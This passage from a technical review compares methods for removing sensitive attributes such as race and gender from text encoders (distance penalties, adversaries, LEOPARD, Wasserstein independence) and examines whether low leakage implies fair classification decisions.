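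The exact 50.0% for W needs some caution, because a probe that gives every text the same label also scores 50.0% on balanced data. A probe would be expected to do this if Z contained nothing about S, but it might also do so if the W penalty had made the vectors so small that the probe failed to learn from them. The paper reports no measurement of vector size that would rule this out.

Without a penalty, BERT leaked more than the recurrent encoder, up to 79.1% on the mention task. The adversary hardly reduced this leakage. The new distances made a much larger difference with BERT. On sentiment, Sinkhorn reduced leakage to 54.3% with a task accuracy of 73.8%, whereas the MI method leaked 70.3% with almost the same accuracy (74.5%).

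The table gives one λ per method and task, and the paper doesn't explain the choice. The MI result for sentiment with BERT uses λ = 0.1, while the one for mention uses λ = 10 and leaks much less. A stronger MI penalty on sentiment might also have reduced leakage, though with a greater loss of accuracy, so the sentiment comparison may exaggerate Sinkhorn's advantage.

J and FR did worse overall. With BERT they reduced task accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%, and leakage was still between 56.7% and 60.0%. In three of these four results the paper gives the same number for both (56.7, 57.4 and 60.0), which looks like a copying error.

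### Speed, control and monitoring

Removing the extra networks saved some time. With the recurrent encoder, one pass through the training data took 507 to 544 seconds with the new penalties, 551 with the adversary and 663 with the MI method (the paper gives no unit, but seconds fit). With BERT, the new penalties took 2,290 to 2,347 seconds, the adversary 2,424 and the MI method 2,689. The new penalties therefore took 13 to 23% less time than the MI method, but only 1 to 8% less than the adversary. Colombo and colleagues describe trained penalties as difficult or even prohibitive to use on large datasets, but these timings don't support so strong a claim. The larger benefit may be having fewer settings to tune, though the paper doesn't measure how much tuning each method needed.

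A penalty is also more useful if its value indicates how much information remains. To test this, Colombo and colleagues saved five versions of each model during training, trained a probe on each, and correlated the penalty's value with leakage. The adversarial and MI penalties correlated poorly with leakage. For the new distances, the correlation was at least 0.78 in absolute value, except for J on the mention task with both encoders and FR on the mention task with BERT. Someone training an encoder with W, MMD or Sinkhorn could therefore use the penalty as a rough indication of leakage and run the probe only for the final check. But a high correlation doesn't imply fine control over leakage, because two clusters of models, one with high leakage and one with low, would be enough to produce it.

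With BERT, the results fell into two regimes with a steep transition between them. Small values of λ gave light protection without hurting task performance, while larger values gave strong protection but destroyed features that the task needed. Colombo and colleagues had criticised the same behaviour in vCLUB-S in 2021, and in 2022 they acknowledged that Sinkhorn gives less control.

### Do the tables support the recommendations?

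Colombo and colleagues recommend W for recurrent encoders trained from scratch and Sinkhorn for pretrained encoders such as BERT. The first recommendation fits the DIAL results, although the text gives W's best λ as 1 and the table uses 10. The case for Sinkhorn is weaker. They write that W, J and FR can remove S from BERT's vectors only with a large loss in task performance. But at λ = 0.01, W reached 79.0% accuracy and 53.0% leakage on the mention task, a loss of only 2.7 points of accuracy. The corresponding loss for Sinkhorn was 3.3 points, with 0.7 points less leakage. The paper's training curves indicate that W may well fail at larger values of λ, but a user would choose the smaller value.

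Other penalties also do better on PAN, where S is age or gender and the task is again mention. These are the figures for BERT, in the same format as before.

| Penalty | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 / 65.0 | 87.0 / 65.0 |
| Adversary | 87.0 / 60.0 | 87.3 / 61.3 |
| MI | 86.2 / 62.0 | 86.8 / 63.9 |
| W | 84.3 / 52.1 | 83.7 / 51.7 |
| MMD | 85.2 / 54.4 | 85.7 / 51.4 |
| Sinkhorn | 80.2 / 52.4 | 80.7 / 51.7 |

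MMD kept five points more task accuracy than Sinkhorn for both attributes, and it leaked slightly less information about gender. W was at least as good as Sinkhorn in every result. Across the four tests with BERT, Sinkhorn had the best balance between accuracy and leakage only on DIAL sentiment. Each setting was run only once, so differences of about a point may be chance, but a five-point gap for both attributes is less likely to be. For BERT, MMD or W with a small λ therefore seems at least as good a starting point as Sinkhorn.

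The PAN results for gender with the recurrent encoder are unusable. For the adversary, MI, W, J and FR, both task accuracy and leakage are identical to the DIAL mention results. The leakage figures for MMD and Sinkhorn also match those on DIAL, but are swapped. Different tweets and a different attribute are very unlikely to produce this by chance. The published conference version contains the same error. The age results do not have this problem. There, MMD was slightly more accurate than W (83.3% against 82.9%), with nearly the same leakage (50.1% against 50.0%).

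The MI baseline also performs worse than the earlier paper's results would suggest. With a similar recurrent encoder, the method reached chance-level leakage on DIAL in 2021 but leaked about 56% on both tasks in 2022. The later probe had one more layer, which could account for some of the difference. Training was also cut from 100,000 steps to 30,000, and the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. Such a change may do more harm to a method that has to train extra networks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that trained penalties are sensitive to their settings, but weaker evidence that the new distances would beat a well-tuned MI method. The MI estimator KNIFE later succeeded on the same two tasks, which is another reason to doubt that they would.

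## Is the attribute really gone, and is the classifier then fair?

In the best results of the 2022 paper, a probe scored exactly 50.0% on the sensitive attribute S. If the best possible classifier scored 50% on two equally large groups, S would be gone, because that classifier's accuracy is

A = ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' distributions, P₀ and P₁, give to the same set of vectors. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. But a particular probe's accuracy can be well below A, so a score of 50% doesn't prove that they are equal. The score also has a margin of error, about one percentage point either way with 10,000 test tweets.

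### Do probes find the attribute or quirks of the sample?

A score above 50% can mislead too, because a probe may learn patterns that hold only in one collection of texts. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* by repeating Elazar and Goldberg's mention experiment for age and gender. They trained the probes on PAN tweets and tested them first on held-out PAN authors, then on texts from other sources. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for an encoder trained without an adversary, then with one.

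| Test data | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out PAN authors | 67.9 / 53.5 | 56.8 / 53.7 |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | – | 50.9 / 52.6 |
| Another set of tweets | – | 51.6 / 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 / 55.1 | 50.9 / 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 / 50.3 | 50.4 / 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 / 50.2 | 50.3 / 48.3 |

Outside PAN, almost every score was close to chance; the one clear exception was age on blogs after adversarial training. Scores were near chance even for encoders trained without an adversary, so there was little sign of transferable information about gender to remove. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 people some of the tweets whose authors' gender the probes had identified most confidently. These people's ratings did not differ significantly between tweets by men and tweets by women.

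Both ACL papers cite this study as evidence that information about S remains after adversarial training. The first row of the table supports that, but the study's main finding is that this evidence mostly disappears on new samples. Barrett and colleagues write that their results don't show whether adversarial training works well or badly.

Their test shows that the rule a probe learned on PAN fails elsewhere, but a new probe trained on blogs might find other signs of gender in the same encoder's vectors. They also don't report how well a classifier trained directly on the text would transfer, and it might do just as badly. They did not test race. Elazar and Goldberg had found more leakage of race on tweets the encoder had never seen, although those tweets also came from DIAL, where the labels depend partly on the words. The doubt therefore applies mainly to PAN, which has only 436 authors.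 When a penalty lowers leakage on PAN to 50%, some of what it removes may be quirks of those authors.

### Removing the attribute from a finished representation

More recent work also matches the distributions of the groups, but leaves the encoder alone. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, take the vectors from a finished encoder and discard some of their directions. Their method, LEOPARD, replaces each vector z with

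z′ = UUᵀz

where U is a matrix with r perpendicular columns of length one. This projection keeps r dimensions and deletes the rest. Training chooses U to minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups' projected vectors, plus a penalty that keeps the columns close to perpendicular. The number r sets the trade-off that λ sets in the ACL papers, with a smaller r removing more.

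LEOPARD addresses practical weaknesses of MMD by combining five kernel widths, scaled to the average distance between vectors, and using batches of at least 8,192 biographies or 2,048 tweets, compared with 64 texts in the timing runs of the 2022 paper. A "cascaded" version first applies an existing method that equalises the groups' means. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that the basic version had trouble removing strong linear signals, even though MMD should in theory detect a difference in means.

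They tested LEOPARD on DIAL and on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that pass the vectors through a trained nonlinear network. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the leakage that a nonlinear probe found, in per cent.

| Method | Bios: profession / gender | DIAL: sentiment / race |
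|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 / 99.4 | 75.8 / 88.0 |
| FaRM | 55.6 / 58.8 | 73.9 / 53.7 |
| KRaM | 51.4 / 56.4 | 73.9 / 53.7 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, r = 150 | 65.5 / 55.9 | – |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, r = 50 | 54.1 / 54.1 | – |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, r = 15 | – | 70.2 / 57.2 |

Always guessing the larger gender group on Bios gives 53.5% accuracy, so predicting gender after applying LEOPARD with r = 50 was close to chance. But accuracy on professions fell by 26 points. With r = 150, LEOPARD kept 10 to 14 points more accuracy on professions than the older methods and leaked slightly less information about gender. On DIAL, the older methods did better in both respects, which Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute to the limits of a linear projection.

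The ranking also depends on the measure. Besides the probe's accuracy, they report a description length, which is higher when S is harder for a probe to predict. On Bios, FaRM had the best description length (237 kilobits, against 194 for LEOPARD with r = 50) but the worst probe accuracy of the methods in the table.

LEOPARD's result on DIAL is close to that of the MMD penalty in the 2022 paper, which reached 71.0% accuracy and 56.2% leakage on sentiment with BERT. But the studies used different encoders and probes, and leakage without any removal was 76.7% in one and 88.0% in the other, so the similar results don't show that the methods are equally good. The methods also work differently. The 2022 penalty acts while the encoder learns to predict Y, so the encoder can rearrange all its features for that task, whereas LEOPARD has no access to Y and can only delete directions. A method like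 LEOPARD therefore suits someone who cannot retrain the encoder or doesn't yet know the task, while a training penalty suits a task that is fixed in advance.

### Does zero leakage imply fair decisions?

Write Ŷ for the label that the classifier predicts. Two common definitions of group fairness are

- demographic parity: P(Ŷ=1 | S=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1)
- equal opportunity: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=1)

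In hiring, demographic parity means the same share of men and women get an interview. Equal opportunity means the same share of *suitable* men and women get one, so the true positive rates are equal. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates.

In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argue that zero leakage guarantees all three if every combination of Y and S is equally common:

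1. If nothing can predict S from Z, then Z and S are independent.
2. The classifier computes Ŷ from Z alone, so Ŷ and S are independent too. This is demographic parity.
3. Half the texts in each group are positive, so demographic parity makes the *sum* of the true and false positive rates the same in both groups.
4. Each of the two rates must therefore be the same in both groups.

The argument works up to step 3, but step 4 does not follow. Suppose Z is a single bit that equals Y for one group and is a coin flip for the other. In both groups Z is 1 half the time, so no probe can beat 50%. A classifier that outputs Z has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in the first group, and 50% for both in the second. The two rates sum to 100% in both groups, even though the classifier is always right for the first group and no better than chance for the second. An encoder that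 captured the mood of standard English but not of African-American English would be a milder case.

Equal opportunity would follow if Z were independent of S among texts with the same task label Y. One could aim for this by computing the 2022 paper's distance separately for each label and adding the results.

Low leakage also gives a weaker guarantee of demographic parity than no leakage. With two equally large groups, the gap in positive prediction rates can be as large as TV(P₀, P₁), which is 2A − 1, where A is the accuracy of the best possible probe. The Sinkhorn penalty left 54.3% leakage on DIAL sentiment with BERT. Even if no probe could do better, the gap could reach 8.6 percentage points, and a more accurate probe would mean a higher limit.

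The goals conflict when the data are unbalanced. Suppose 80% of men's texts and 20% of women's are positive, with equal numbers of each. A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity but gives men four times as many positive predictions as women. If Z is independent of gender, a classifier using only Z must give both groups the same rate of positive predictions, and its accuracy cannot exceed 70%. Such a classifier can satisfy equalised odds only if its predictions are unrelated to Y.

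Neither ACL paper reports a group fairness gap, so their results don't show whether removal made the classifiers fairer.

### Leakage and fairness gaps in experiments

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, measured leakage and fairness gaps for eight models, with five training runs each. They used Bios and a version of the DIAL tweets called Moji. The Moji training data are deliberately skewed, with 80% of happy tweets in African-American English and 80% of sad ones in standard English, but the test data are balanced. The fairness gap is the root mean square, across task labels, of the difference in true positive rates between the two groups.

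The table shows five of the models. "Adversaries" uses three adversaries trained to detect different signals. "Gate" rebalances the training data and gives the classifier the sensitive attribute as an input. Shen and colleagues' own contrastive methods penalise the encoder for placing texts from the same group close together, either across all texts or separately for each task label. Each cell gives task accuracy (%), the fairness gap (percentage points) and leakage (%).

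| Method | Moji | Bios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 / 38.8 / 87.9 | 82.3 / 14.9 / 98.0 |
| Adversaries | 75.6 / 9.6 / 78.8 | 81.9 / 9.4 / 88.6 |
| Gate | 76.2 / 9.9 / 100.0 | 83.7 / 9.6 / 100.0 |
| Contrastive, all texts | 75.8 / 11.9 / 54.2 | 82.1 / 15.7 / 76.3 |
| Contrastive, by task label | 74.1 / 15.9 / 80.1 | 81.8 / 14.8 / 84.9 |

Gate shows most clearly that hiding S isn't necessary for a small fairness gap. A probe could recover S from Gate's vectors every time, yet Gate had among the smallest gaps and the highest accuracy. Partial removal isn't sufficient either, since on Bios the contrastive method for all texts reduced leakage by more than 20 points without reducing the gap. Applying the penalty by task label should in theory suit equal opportunity better, but it did worse on Moji, though leakage was still 80.1%, far from independence.

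Across the methods, Shen and colleagues found correlations of 0.07 on Moji and −0.22 on Bios between the fairness of representations and the fairness of decisions. They calculated these from 20,000 simulated points for each of five groups of methods, but the simulated points cannot add evidence beyond the eight models. They also chose each model's settings for accuracy and a small fairness gap rather than low leakage. Only one model came near 50% leakage, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of near-complete removal.

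The fairness results for LEOPARD include stronger removal on balanced DIAL data, which more than halved the gap in true positive rates. Without removal, the gap was 15.0 points and leakage was 88.0%. KRaM reduced the gap to 6.6 points and leakage to 53.7%. The basic version of LEOPARD leaked more (56.8%) but had a smaller gap (4.2 points). Its sentiment accuracy was also 6.5 points lower than KRaM's, which may explain part of the difference.

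In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) found a more encouraging relationship between disentanglement and fairness for images, but they use "disentangled" to mean that separate parts of a vector track separate causes of variation. They proved that even a perfect model of Y given the input can violate demographic parity when Y and S are independent. Across 12,600 representations learned without labels for S, higher values on five of the six disentanglement scores consistently went with fairer predictions. This supports separating S from other features, which is different from deleting it.

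### Targeting the predictions instead

Another option is to make the classifier's decisions independent of S without trying to clean the whole representation. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, proposed a method of this kind, which Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, extended with more theory and experiments. It works on top of a frozen encoder:

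1. Train a network to predict S from the encoder's vectors, then freeze it. Call its last hidden layer Z_S.
2. Train a second network to predict Y. Call its last hidden layer Z_Y.
3. While training the second network, penalise statistical dependence between Z_Y and Z_S.

The penalty is the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is mutual information with the Wasserstein distance in place of the KL divergence:

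I_W(U;V) = W₁(P_UV, P_U ⊗ P_V)

A lemma in the 2025 paper links this measure to fairness. For the prediction Ŷ and the attribute S,

I_W(Ŷ;S) = c · Σ_s P(S=s) Σ_y |P(Ŷ=y | S=s) − P(Ŷ=y)|

where c is a constant that depends on the choice of distance. The measure is thus zero exactly when demographic parity holds. With two labels and two equally large groups, it is proportional to the gap in positive predictions. The second half of the lemma gives a similar formula for equal opportunity.

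But training minimises the dependence between hidden layers, not between Ŷ and S. Leteno and colleagues connect the two with further bounds, which become loose if the first network often gets S wrong. On Moji it was wrong 11.5% of the time. With two labels and two balanced groups, that alone adds 46 percentage points to the bound on the demographic parity gap. The guarantee is therefore weak on Moji, where the case for the method rests on its measured results. The method also needs a trained critic to estimate the Wasserstein distance, which brings back the nested training loop that the method in the 2022 ACL paper was designed to avoid.

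On Moji, the method reduced the fairness gap from 38.8 to 8.6 points and raised accuracy from 72.3% to 75.2%, but leakage fell only from 87.9% to 86.9%. On Bios, the gap fell from 14.9 to 11.0 points, accuracy hardly changed, and leakage was still 96.5%.

Two variants that Leteno and colleagues tested on Moji show even more clearly that lower leakage does not ensure fairness, since both hid S better than the standard method but were much less fair. When they applied the penalty to the networks' output layers instead of their hidden layers, leakage fell to 64.5%, but the fairness gap rose to 29.8 points. When they replaced Z_S with the predicted group label, leakage was 81.0% and the gap was 35.0 points.

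The method does not need sensitive labels in the target data, because the first network can learn S from other data. For the main Bios result, that network learned from 1% of the training biographies. Leteno and colleagues also trained it on either 8,640 artificial sentences or 2,700 generated descriptions of people instead. It still predicted gender on Bios with about 98% accuracy, and the final fairness gap was 11.1 points in both cases, compared with 11.0 when it learned from the biographies.

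Transfer was harder when they removed gendered words such as "she" and "husband" from the generated descriptions. Accuracy on gender in Bios dropped to 75.3% and varied widely between runs. Adding a penalty for differences between the two datasets' representations raised the accuracy to 98.0%, and the final fairness gap fell from 13.2 to 11.3 points. They could not repeat the transfer test for race because they had no second dataset with suitable dialect labels.

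Neither version of the study uses the methods from the two ACL papers as baselines, and the ACL papers don't report fairness gaps, so there is no direct evidence on which approach produces fairer classifiers.

In their 2025 paper, Leteno and colleagues also consider whether prompting a large language model could replace this kind of training, but they don't test it. They cite a 2024 study by Atwood and colleagues, which found that prompts gave limited control over fairness and that training penalties offered a better compromise between fairness and accuracy. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the result may not hold for current ones. Leteno and colleagues did test a larger encoder, built on the language model Mistral-7B. Without any penalty, it raised accuracy on Bios from 82.3% to 85.5%, but the fairness gap was still 13.9 points and leakage was 97.9%. Adding their penalty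 reduced the gap to 10.0 points but left leakage at 97.8%.
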